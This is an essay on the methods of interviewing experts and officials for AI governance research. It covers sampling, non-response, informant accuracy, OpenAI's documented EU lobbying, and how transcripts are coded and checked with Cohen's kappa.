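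It is hard to be sure which way Field and colleagues' study is biased. Krueger is known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, and someone who thinks these warnings are silly has less reason to spend an hour being interviewed. Many of the invitees had written papers or attended workshops on the subject, so they had probably thought about it more than most AI researchers. One participant said he doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Field and colleagues say that they deliberately paid attention to contrarian views and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

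Another 25 interviews with the same kind of people would not show whether those who declined were more sceptical, but two simple checks would help. Many of the invitees had published papers, so a research team could read what the people who declined had written. It could also email them a single question, since some people who won't give an hour-long interview will answer a short email.

### When enough interviews are enough

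Interviewers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed the research on sample sizes in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* and put theme saturation at nine interviews. This figure helps in planning a budget, but it doesn't show how many people in the population hold each view. Saturation also comes sooner when interviewees resemble each other. Nine friends from one safety team will soon repeat one another, and a researcher could mistake this for having heard everything.

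Some critics reject saturation more thoroughly. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke use a form of thematic analysis in which researchers develop themes by interpreting the data, so there is no fixed set of themes to exhaust. According to Simply Psychology's *Data Saturation In Thematic Analysis*, they prefer "information power", the idea that a researcher needs fewer participants if each has more relevant things to say.

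Kirsti Malterud and her colleagues, who proposed this idea in 2016, listed five things that affect it: how narrow the study's aim is, how specific the participants' experience is to that aim, how much theory the researcher can build on, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis compares many cases or goes deeply into a few.

Information power suits elite interviews well, but researchers judge for themselves how informative their interviews were, and readers who can't see the transcripts have to trust that judgment.

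There is also a simple formula for the chance that a study will pick up a view at all. If a proportion *p* of the population holds the view, then one randomly chosen interviewee fails to hold it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent interviewees all fail to hold it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them holds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that 10% of the staff at a lab hold some view. Five random interviews would have a 41% chance of including someone who holds it, nine would have a 61% chance, and seventeen, the number that Carnegie Endowment did in India, would have an 83% chance. A researcher who stopped after nine random interviews because nothing new was coming up would still quite often have missed the view.

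Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, calls this probability the power of a study and also interprets it as the share of views a study should find. Seventeen interviews should turn up about 83% of the views that are each held by 10% of people.

The formula fails for snowball samples because the interviews are not independent. In a field of ten equal-sized cliques, a view held by everyone in one clique and nobody else has 10% support. A researcher who starts with one random person and follows referrals within that person's clique has only a 10% chance of finding the view in seventeen interviews, the same as with one interview. Starting in three different cliques would raise the chance to 30% with the same total number of interviews.

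Real cliques overlap, so actual studies do better than this. Asking each person to suggest someone who disagrees with them, as Field and colleagues did, can make a rare view easier to find than in a random sample.

Refusals also distort the formula's result, because *p* has to be the share of people willing to talk who hold the view. If 10% of staff hold a view, and 10% of them accept an interview compared with 25% of everyone else, only about 4% of those who accept will hold the view. The chance that seventeen interviews will include someone who holds it then falls from 83% to about 52%.

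### Two expert panels

Five interviews can be enough when a study uses them only to gather ideas. *AI Security Priorities*, by RAND and Irregular, drew on five interviews from 30 invitations. One interviewee worked for the US government, one for the British government, one in industry and two for non-profits. The interviews only had to supply ideas for projects, so hearing from different parts of the field mattered more than having a representative sample.

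A later workshop also made it possible to fill a gap in these interviews. Its fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) could add projects of their own before they rated the list. The final list had 68 projects, up from 60.

The ratings depend much more on who attended. The workshop participants scored each project's importance from 1 to 5, and the team converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. If one of fourteen raters changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by more than 6 points, or by even more if some participants had not scored that project. Only about 4 points separate the project ranked first for importance, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, from the one ranked fourth, so one different participant could have changed the order. The team acknowledges that the conversion may amplify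 extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements.

The team based its cost-effectiveness estimates partly on how much effort each project would take, as scored by seven other experts out of about twenty invited. Developing ways to audit AI companies' security was among the projects that scored well on both importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells security assessments and audits to frontier labs, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. People in a security company's professional network may also be more likely than others to think companies need security audits.

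The recommendation may still be right, and the team disclosed the conflict of interest in detail. RAND also asked its peer reviewers to look for features of the method that could favour the companies involved. But reviewers can't tell from the scores how a panel recruited by someone else would have voted.

The people missing from a panel are easier to identify in Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), *Governing rapid technological change*. They ran a Policy Delphi, a survey that asks experts several rounds of questions to bring out their disagreements about policy. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to answer questions on the future of European AI governance. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. In total, 29 different people took part, about 14% of those invited, almost the same rate as in Field and colleagues'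 study.

Only two of the 22 respondents in the first round came from industry, and only one of the 19 in the second. In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, which Ojanen and colleagues count as a high level of consensus. If a quarter of the panel had come from industry and all of them had supported self-regulation, while everyone else answered as this panel did, disagreement would have been 60%. Even under this harsh assumption, most respondents would still have disagreed, but there would no longer be a high level of consensus.

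Ojanen and colleagues accept that the make-up of their panel may have increased its faith in formal regulation and industrial policy. The panel's main conclusion was that European AI law's usefulness as the technology changes will depend mostly on how well authorities enforce and update it. The researchers think this finding is less likely to be biased because companies want legal certainty too. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company can want clear rules without wanting a well-funded regulator to enforce them.

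The Delphi offers a small check on non-response. The researchers used the same contact list for both rounds, so the seven people who joined in the second round had received the first questionnaire but not completed it. Their answers did not differ systematically from those of the twelve who returned. This is reassuring, but seven people are weak evidence about the 174 who answered neither round.

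### When a random sample would be a mistake

All of these problems come from treating interviewees as a sample of a larger group. In *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, Tansey (2007) argues that researchers who use process tracing to reconstruct events should sample non-randomly. They need to interview people who took part in the events, and a random sample could leave out the most important ones.

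Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe Masullo's research on Colombian villages that refused to cooperate with armed groups. He needed to talk to people who had been community leaders when the villages made that choice, sometimes decades earlier, and to others who had been present. A random sample of current residents would have included people who moved in afterwards.

Tansey's argument works best for claims about why somebody made a decision. If four people agreed on the wording of a rule, a researcher who interviews all four has no sampling error. The argument also works for some claims about what an organisation does. One well-placed manager can explain who must sign off before a lab releases a model. But a researcher who claims that staff often skip the sign-off needs a broader sample of staff to show how common this is.

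When a claim is about what people believe, the argument holds only if those people are the interviewees themselves, as with a claim about what a particular minister hoped a law would achieve. It doesn't support a claim that lab researchers in general fear automated AI research. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo accept that representativeness can matter within process tracing too. For example, if part of an explanation is that opinion inside a company turned against a product, the researcher has to show that it did, and a few memorable interviews won't be enough.

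Refusals cause a different problem when the aim is to reconstruct events. If the only official who opposed a draft declines to talk, interviewing ten more of its supporters won't make up for it, and the account may be detailed and consistent but leave out the disagreement. It helps to list the people on each side of a decision before sending any invitations, and to report which of them refused.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo also suggest stopping once several people who had the same role in an event give the same account, because another interview would add little. Occasionally a single interview is nearly enough. They cite research by the political scientist Tasha Fairfield on a 2005 reform in Chile that ended a tax subsidy favouring the rich. A deputy from the right-wing opposition told her that his side could have blocked the reform but reluctantly accepted it to avoid hurting its presidential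 candidates. He had little reason to invent such an unflattering account, so interviews with more opposition deputies would probably have done little more than confirm it.

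## How interviews are run, and how accurate the answers are

The Chilean deputy's account was convincing because it reflected badly on his own side. Few answers come with a reason like that to believe them, so researchers have to judge the rest by how the interviewer asked the question and whatever other evidence they can check.

### Preparing and running the session

Harvey asks senior managers for about half an hour and typically gets about 45 minutes, which is too little time to spend on facts the interviewer could have looked up. Ma and Seidl describe a study in which two researchers interviewed British company directors. In the days before each interview, the researchers collected public information about the director's board posts and the events those boards had dealt with. They then asked about those events, which made it harder for the directors to answer with general remarks about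 good governance. Someone preparing to interview staff at an AI company could do the same with the dates of its model releases, old versions of its safety policy, and its system cards, the documents where it reports its tests of each model.

Interviewers who show some of their background knowledge discourage vague answers, but they can also suggest an answer to the interviewee. When a chief executive told Ma and Seidl that times had been stressful, they asked whether this was because of falling results in North America. They weren't studying the firm's results and only wanted to show that they followed the news. If they had been studying what causes executives stress, the question would have made the answer weak evidence, because the chief executive only had to say yes.

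Harvey recommends that inexperienced researchers leave elites until near the end of their fieldwork, when they know the subject and their own questions better. Menzies, by contrast, prefers to get some big names early so that others will follow. Researchers can reconcile the two by practising first on people who left AI companies long ago and whose answers the study doesn't need.

Interviewers usually leave sensitive questions until late, once the two people have got used to each other. But an executive may end the meeting before they come up. It is safer to ask the question the study depends on by the middle of the session, and to leave for the end only questions the study can do without.

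Open questions, which people answer in their own words, should come before closed ones, which offer a choice of answers. Harvey asked British expatriates "Why would you return to the UK?" before asking them to rate five possible reasons from 0 to 10. If the ratings had come first, someone might have mentioned contributing to Britain's economic development, one of the five reasons, only because it was on the list.

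Lists do help people remember, though. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984), a review of research on how well people report past events, describes a study of clinic visits for chronic conditions. When at least four months had passed, interviewees without a checklist left out 84% of what they should have reported, and those with one left out 66%. So an interviewer who wants to use a prepared list of answers should show it after the open question, and note which answers came before it.

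### Asking for a dated event

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI company cuts its safety testing short. The question "How did commercial pressure affect the safety testing of your latest model?" is leading because it assumes that there was pressure and that it had an effect. "How do you make sure your models are safe before release?" is just as leading, because it assumes that the company does make sure and invites the interviewee to recite a policy.

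A neutral version would be:

"Please think of the last model release you worked on. When did your team get the final version of the model, when did the company release it, and what testing, if any, took place in between?"

The company has published the release date, so the researcher can check part of the answer straight away and ask colleagues about the rest. The words "if any" make it easy for the interviewee to say that no testing took place. Asking about the last release stops the interviewee from choosing the one that went best. If the answer is that the team had four days, the researcher can ask what it would have done with more time, which lets the interviewee bring up commercial pressure without prompting. The interviewee can also give an innocent explanation, such as thorough testing of a nearly identical earlier version.

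Asking about events also avoids mistaking a rule for a practice. Between 1930 and 1932 the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove around the United States with a Chinese couple. In Bernard and colleagues' summary, 184 restaurants served them and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to them all to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% answered no. The comparison is imperfect because the person who replied may not have been the one at the front desk, and the couple had arrived with a white American. But research on companies often has the same gap, because a head of policy describes the rule while the engineer on duty decides what happens.

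Follow-up questions matter as much as the first question. Harvey cites a study in which student interviewers tended to accept an answer without asking the person to explain it. Ma and Seidl plan their follow-ups in advance. For every strategic issue that comes up, they ask where the idea came from, who was involved and how it developed. Researchers could ask the same questions about a clause in an AI law.

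### Recordings, video calls and quote checks

Ma and Seidl have been surprised at how readily business leaders agree to be recorded. They advise offering to switch the recorder off when an interviewee looks uneasy, without waiting to be asked. In one such interview, a company director talked about working with someone who later became the central figure in a major corporate collapse.

A recording preserves the exact words and lets a colleague check the interviewer's reading of them. Notes depend on the interviewer's memory, so it is best to write them up the same day and mark which phrases are word for word. Using both methods in one study can bias the published quotations. If contented staff agree to be recorded and worried staff don't, most of the quotations will come from the contented ones.

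Video calls are easier to fit into a busy person's day, and they let a researcher speak to people in several countries in one week. They also let people talk from home. Harvey cites researchers who found that employees spoke more freely about their own opinions outside the office. But the interviewer can't tell who else is in the room, and an official who might have handed over an unpublished draft in person may not want to email it. Lab staff are safer taking the call on their own computer, since their employer may monitor one it supplied.

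Many researchers, including Menzies, let interviewees check their quotes before publication. This catches mistakes, especially on technical points, and interviewees are often better than the researcher at spotting details that would identify them. It also gives them, or their company's lawyers, a chance to take back an awkward admission. A researcher can limit this by agreeing at the start that interviewees may correct facts and remove identifying details but may not rewrite their opinions. The published study should report how many people asked for changes and what kind, so that readers can tell whether interviewees corrected a few dates or removed much of their criticism.

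### Why an answer can be wrong

Sometimes an interviewee describes a decision they did not witness. People who work near a decision pick up a version of it and may repeat it as if they had been there. Widner's questions about involvement should reveal some of these cases, and the researcher can check the answers against minutes, calendars or another participant's account.

Other interviewees were there but have **forgotten** what happened. The researcher can test their memory by asking something about the same period that the researcher already knows. An official who misdates the publication of a draft law by six months has probably misdated private meetings too. Making "I don't remember" an easy answer also helps. In one study of wages that Bernard and colleagues review, people's reports of past pay differed from published figures by 6.0% on average, only slightly more than the 5.1% for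 current pay. Respondents left out 29% of past salaries but only 3% of current ones, and the investigators suggested that people who couldn't remember had declined to guess.

People's memories can also change to fit later events. After a model causes a scandal, the people who worked on it may sincerely remember having had doubts all along, even if they had none. Confidence and detail don't show that a memory is accurate, because someone who has told a story many times can tell it confidently and in detail. To check the account, the researcher needs something the same person said or wrote at the time, such as an email, a talk or an earlier interview.

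An interviewee who repeats the company's official line may know it is wrong or may never have thought about it. The researcher can compare the interviewee's wording with the company's press releases and ask for an example from their own work. If several colleagues use the same phrase and none can give an example, their answers don't corroborate each other. The statement may still be true, but the interviews add almost no evidence beyond the press release.

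Some interviewees want to influence the result. A policy chief may hope a study will prevent a law, and a dismissed employee may hope it will lead to one. The researcher should work out what each interviewee would gain from being believed, ask someone who would lose from the claim to respond to it, and check whether the interviewee tells other audiences the same thing. A motive doesn't make a statement false, and some people have a grievance because of what they saw.

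The direction of the errors helps to tell these cases apart. If people have just forgotten, some of their mistakes should make them look better and others worse. If nearly all the mistakes are flattering, people have probably rebuilt the story or are trying to make a good impression.

### How accurate people turn out to be

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. He had validated the original accounts, and 58% of the later ones did not agree with them. The errors seemed systematic, and he suggested that the executives had either misremembered or wanted to make their past behaviour look good. The design is strong because it compares each executive's two accounts, so differences of opinion between managers can't explain the result.

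The 58% partly depends on the questionnaire. If some executives would have answered the same questions differently a day later, some of the disagreement comes from the questions rather than from memory. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and concluded that the situation was "not so dire" and that researchers could use retrospective reports if the measure behind them was reliable enough. Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that they had not fully represented important aspects of his research. Both sides leave room for using executives' memories with care, but neither gives a reason to accept them unchecked.

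In 1984, Bernard and colleagues reviewed studies of child care, health, communication and other subjects, most of which compared what people said with records or direct observation. They concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". They were summarizing very different studies and didn't calculate this figure as an average. "In some way" covers small slips as well as complete inventions.

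Three of the reviewers had run seven of the experiments themselves. In one, a group of deaf people in the Washington area who communicated by teletype, a machine for sending typed messages, ranked one another by how often they were in touch. Twenty-five of them then logged their messages for three weeks. They had ranked the person they contacted most among their top four only 52% of the time. In another, 54 people went through a list of 387 teletype owners and picked out those they had been in touch with over the past month. They were right about half the time. Across all seven experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. Those who usually kept records, such as amateur radio operators, did no better than the others.

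Reporting on one of these experiments in *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded that what people say about their communications bears "no resemblance to their behavior". This is an exaggeration, since someone who is right half the time when choosing from 387 names is doing far better than guessing. In *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987) used principles of memory from cognitive psychology to predict which kinds of errors different people would make, and their data strongly supported the predictions.

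Several other studies in the 1984 review are closer to the concerns of someone interviewing officials:

- **Sick leave.** A study compared 433 British government employees' reports of their sick leave over four and a half months with the official record. Of the 205 who had taken none, 192 (94%) said so correctly. Of the 228 who had taken some, only 74 (32%) gave the right answer.
- **Voting.** After the 1976 US presidential election, 27 of 1,417 people who had voted (2%) denied it. Of 736 who had neither registered nor voted, 217 (29%) claimed that they had voted.
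- **Dates.** Crime victims placed 73% of incidents in the correct month if they had happened within three months of the interview, but only 49% of those up to 11 months old.
- **Public and private facts.** Community leaders in rural Mexico agreed with one another, and were accurate, about when their village got electricity. They agreed very little about how many people there customarily ate eggs.

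The voting errors were strikingly lopsided. People rarely denied having done something respectable, but they quite often claimed credit for something they hadn't done.

None of these studies involved AI officials or lab staff, so the 50% and 58% figures do not establish the error rate for interviews about the AI Act. Most of the health and communication studies asked ordinary people about routine matters, and a minister is more likely to remember the night negotiators settled a law than a citizen is to remember a phone call. Officials can also check their diaries and emails before an interview, while the amateur radio operators answered from memory.

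Other differences make the problem worse. The teletype owners had no reason to mislead anyone, but a lab employee may be worried about their job, their shares or their company's reputation. Interviewees are also often asked about events further in the past. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so a researcher who asks in 2026 about its origins relies on memories that are five years old. According to RAND's *The Quality of Retrospective Data* (2001), researchers know less about whether findings on short-term recall apply over longer periods.

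The results on communication probably carry over best, because researchers who study lobbying ask similar questions, such as whom an official met, how often, and who did most of the talking. An official's answer about which companies visited most often is weak evidence without the meeting records, but it is a reason to request them.

Golden's design would also be easy to repeat. In 2027, someone could ask the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed what they had thought in 2025, and compare their answers with the original interviews. This would give the field its own figure for how accurately interviewees recall their past views.

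### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals, speaking about the need for global regulation. The next month TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which reported on documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

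One was the Commission's record of a meeting in Brussels in June 2022, at which three OpenAI staff said they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That label would have brought strict legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Another was a seven-page White Paper that OpenAI sent in September 2022 to officials of the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. In it, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself and recommended scrapping an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could be mistaken for human work. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain this amendment.

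The contradiction is real but smaller than the headline suggests. A company can consistently want licences for the most powerful future systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. Altman's testimony also came eight months after the White Paper, and in May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. Still, someone who heard only his speeches would not have known that OpenAI had asked European officials to remove a specific rule.

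Interviews alone would probably not have revealed it either. Perrigo quotes an anonymous Commission official with direct knowledge of the June 2022 meeting. The official recalled that OpenAI seemed afraid of overregulation but didn't explicitly ask for less stringent rules for itself, and said, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." This may be an accurate account of the meeting. But a researcher who had only this interview might have concluded that OpenAI had vague worries and no proposals, although it sent detailed proposals three months later.

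OpenAI's spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for the company's input, and that it had given an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and "commented on the then-draft" of the law. As far as the documents show, nothing in that statement is false, but it leaves out that the comments included a request to delete an amendment. To learn this, an interviewer would have had to ask which amendments OpenAI wanted removed, and few people would think to ask that without seeing the White Paper.

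The documents also establish the dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after both the meeting and the White Paper. Bernard and colleagues describe a common error called telescoping, in which people remember events as more recent than they were. An official interviewed years later could easily place OpenAI's first visit in 2023, when ChatGPT was widely discussed in Brussels, and so wrongly describe the company as reacting to a debate it had already joined.

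The documents don't show whether the lobbying worked. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against heavy obligations for makers of general-purpose systems, and the Parliament might have dropped the amendment anyway. Perrigo reports that the White Paper went to the Commission and the Council, but it was the Parliament that approved the text without the amendment. To find out whether the lobbying mattered, a researcher would need to interview the Parliament's negotiators and ask whether they had seen OpenAI's arguments, and from whom.

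### When there is no other record

Defenders of interviewing point out that documents like these are unusual. OpenAI's plea became public because it was held by an institution that has to release its files on request. Journalists have no similar legal right to see the messages in which a company's managers decided to release a model, and a phone call between a lobbyist and a minister may leave no record. Written records are selective too, since officials write minutes knowing that others may read them. If researchers rejected every claim that rested on memory alone, they could only study what people happened to write down.

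That is a good reason to do the interviews, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. When an interview is the only source, the researcher can still ask for traces that the interviewee may not think of as records, such as a calendar entry, a train ticket or a message sent to a colleague afterwards. If none exists, the researcher should tell readers that the published account rests on one person's memory and say whether that person was in the room.

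A researcher with several interviewees can triangulate, or check an account against independent evidence. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) suggest treating each informant's statement as having some probability of being correct. The more people give the same answer when questioned independently, the more likely it is to be right. The 1986 paper is about cultural knowledge, but the reasoning also works for dates.

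Suppose two officials each try to recall the month in 2022 when a company first visited them. Each is right half the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other eleven months. They will both name the right month 25% of the time and the same wrong month about 2% of the time, so if they agree, there is about a 92% chance that they are right. Suppose instead that the question is whether the company visited at all, and each is again right half the time. They will agree on the wrong answer as often as on the right one, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. This is another reason to ask for dates.

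The calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. Triangulation works well against ordinary forgetting, and against the claims of someone who wasn't there, provided that the others were. It works badly when everyone is wrong in the same way. Bernard and colleagues describe an experiment where people leaving restaurants reported what the waiters and waitresses wore. They agreed much more about the waiters' clothes, although none of the restaurants had waiters. The customers were presumably relying on the same idea of what waiters wear. Colleagues at an AI company may likewise agree that the safety team approved a release because they all know that it is supposed to.

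Adding a document doesn't always corroborate an interview. A press release and an interview with its author are one source, as are two interviewees who heard the story from the same colleague. A minister's motives are even harder to check, because other people can report only what the minister told them or seemed to want.

Some errors of memory are easier to prevent than to correct later. Ma and Seidl describe a study in which researchers interviewed new chief executives six to ten times each during their first two years, which allowed them to follow decisions as they developed. Researchers could interview AI governance negotiators in a similar way during talks. Diplomats tend to be more open once a negotiation is over, however, so interviews held during the talks may capture fresher memories but less candid answers. Holding two interviews could secure some of both benefits. The first would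 be short, take place during the talks and cover only dates, attendance and the order of events, with a promise not to publish until the talks had ended. In the second, held afterwards, the researcher would ask why people did what they did and could compare the answers with those from the first.

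## How transcripts become findings and counts

Researchers turn interviews into findings by coding the transcripts, which means labeling passages so that they can compare and count themes. They may start with fifteen hours of recordings in which people contradict one another and wander off the question. The published study can then report that "most participants" feared something, or that 13 of 17 interviews mentioned it.

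### From a recording to a theme

Researchers first transcribe the recordings, usually with software. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used a private, RAND-hosted copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Software still makes mistakes, and if it turns "we didn't test that" into "we did test that", the finding reverses, so someone should listen again to every passage the study relies on. When an interviewee refuses to be recorded, the interviewer's notes replace the transcript.

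The researchers then remove names, employers and other details that could identify the interviewee. Changing "our Zurich office" to "a European office" protects the interviewee, but it would remove information needed for a study of how Swiss law affects AI companies.

Next comes the labelling. Suppose an engineer at an AI company answers a question about the last model release with these two invented sentences:

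"We got the final version on the Monday and it went out on the Friday. Nobody told us to rush, but we all knew when the launch event was."

One coder labels the first sentence "short testing window". That label already goes beyond what the engineer said, because he or she named two days of the week and didn't call the time short. "Four days from final version to release" would be a safer label.

The second sentence is harder to code. One coder might label it "commercial pressure", since a launch event is a commercial deadline and the engineer mentioned it unprompted. Another might choose "no instruction to hurry", because that is what the engineer said. Both labels are defensible, so whether this interview is included in a count of those that mention commercial pressure depends on the coder. The words "we all knew" add another problem, because the engineer can speak as a respondent about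 their own awareness of the date but is only an informant about what colleagues knew.

The coders then group related labels into themes. The quotation about the four days could go under "time for safety testing", where it would support a finding about safety, or under "how staff learn what managers want", where it would support a finding about management.

Finally, the coders settle their disagreements, normally by discussing them and adding a rule to the codebook, which lists the codes and their definitions. Here the rule might be to apply "release pressure" whenever a speaker connects the pace of testing to a launch date, even if nobody gave an order. The coders must then apply the rule to the transcripts they have already finished, so that all the interviews are coded with the same definitions.

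Researchers choose deductive codes before reading the transcripts and develop inductive codes while reading them. Wei and colleagues used deductive codes for the goals of regulation, the types of company involved and the ways companies influence policy. Field and colleagues used inductive codes. Deductive codes make it easier to compare studies, but coders may force an unexpected answer into the closest existing code. Inductive codes can capture unexpected answers, though another reader might have developed different codes.

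Many studies combine codes taken from theory with codes developed from the interviews. For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They started with codes drawn from the economist Amartya Sen and two theorists of policymaking, Deborah Stone and Charles Lindblom. The first interviewees kept describing decisions they had made with too little knowledge, staff or time, so the team added a code for "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for deciding within such limits.

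### How far two coders agree

If two people code the same passages separately, a reader can see how much the result depends on the coder. The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which they agree. It can mislead, because most codes don't apply to most passages, and two coders who rarely use a code will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

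κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of passages on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed if each had applied the code to the same number of passages but chosen them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders go through 100 passages and decide whether "release pressure" applies to each:

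| | Coder B applies it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies it | 15 | 5 |
| Coder A does not | 5 | 75 |

They agreed on 90 passages, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each applied the code to 20% of passages. By chance, both would apply it to 4% of passages (0.2 × 0.2) and neither would apply it to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

Now suppose the code is rarer. Both coders apply it to the same 2 passages, each applies it to 5 that the other leaves out, and neither applies it to the remaining 88. They still agree on 90% of passages, but they would agree on 87% by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.23. This matters for elite interviews because the most interesting codes, such as "manager overruled the safety team", are often the rarest.

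*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) uses a common convention from Landis and Koch, in which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". In Gaikwad and colleagues' study, two researchers coded the interview transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.812.

A high kappa shows that two people coded the transcripts the same way, but they may both be wrong. Coders usually train together, and if both learn to code any mention of a launch date as pressure, kappa will rise without the coding becoming more accurate. Researchers also have to calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, because the discussion makes their codes agree.

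### Seventeen interviews on regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that companies didn't influence isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good law.

The first author held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics and other researchers; six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; three with people at European think tanks; and one with a British think-tank expert. One was a group interview, so there were more than 17 interviewees. The team found participants through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals, and invited people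 with a range of ideological backgrounds.

The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models, so the study describes how outsiders see the companies' influence. Some of these outsiders compete with company lobbyists for the same officials' attention, which gives them a close view of the lobbying but also a reason to resent it.

The interviewer asked what goals AI regulation should serve, which companies took part in policymaking, and what those companies wanted. Interviewees then saw a table of mechanisms an industry can use to influence policy, with a definition and examples of each. They could add to the table, and the interviewer asked which mechanisms were most relevant to AI. The final table lists 15 mechanisms.

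Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them, such as by presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who influence policymakers, came up in 10, and information management, such as withholding details of how a model was trained, came up in 9. Only one expert mentioned procedural obstruction, and none thought companies were using private threats.

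Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that capture has occurred. Most interviewees feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas in the classic economic theory, big companies seek strict rules that keep out smaller rivals. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition. One of them thought the idea didn't apply when training a model can cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps small rivals out.

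Wei and colleagues compared what they heard with public sources. This worked well for advocacy, since lobbyists have to register. They cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The comparison worked less well for individual cases. Two experts separately brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. But Bloomberg had covered the story, so the two may have had the same source.

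Two of the authors coded the transcripts separately, and the other two refined the codes and settled disagreements. They report "very high" agreement but give no statistic, explaining that the coding was fairly easy and the coders seldom disagreed. This is believable for the mechanisms, because a coder often only had to note which row of the table an interviewee had picked. It is less believable for the open question about the goals of regulation, which produced 14 distinct goals, because the coders had to decide, for example, whether "innovation" and "competitiveness" were one goal or two. They could have calculated a kappa for that question with little extra work, since the separate codings already existed.

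### What "15 of 17" means

In 15 of the study's 17 interviews, people said that AI regulation should try to prevent harm. They were answering an open question, before they had seen the table, so they raised the idea themselves. The 15 who named agenda-setting had a definition of it in front of them, and the list may have jogged their memories or suggested the answer. Their answers show that experts recognise agenda-setting when someone describes it, which is a weaker finding than if they had all raised it themselves.

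Part of the gap between the 15 mentions of agenda-setting and the one mention of procedural obstruction may also reflect how broadly the table defines each, rather than what companies do most. Agenda-setting covers emphasising particular perspectives or data, setting priorities, and framing problems in ways that favour industry. Almost any lobbyist probably does at least one of these. Procedural obstruction has a much narrower definition. Wei and colleagues also changed the table between interviews, adding examples, clarifications and mechanisms that earlier interviewees had suggested, so the first interviewees couldn't pick some of the items that later ones saw.

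Interviewers asked which mechanisms were "currently most relevant", and explained that this could include ones industry was likely to use in future. A follow-up question separated present from future use. The caption on the results chart refers to how many interviews "discussed" each mechanism, but the text introducing the chart refers to interviews in which experts thought the mechanism important. The caption's criterion is much easier to meet, since an interviewee might discuss donations at length to explain why they don't matter.

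The interviewer also asked people whether they had personally seen a mechanism in action. Their answers would separate firsthand accounts from repetition of what people had read, but the headline counts combine the two. "Six interviewees had seen this themselves" would be more informative than "fifteen mentioned it".

None of these counts is an estimate for all AI policy experts. Wei and colleagues didn't choose their 17 experts at random, and they say this could affect how representative the results are. Even in a random sample, a count of 15 out of 17 would be consistent with a true share from about 66% to 97% (95% confidence interval). Agenda-setting and advocacy differ by only two interviews, which is too few to rank one above the other.

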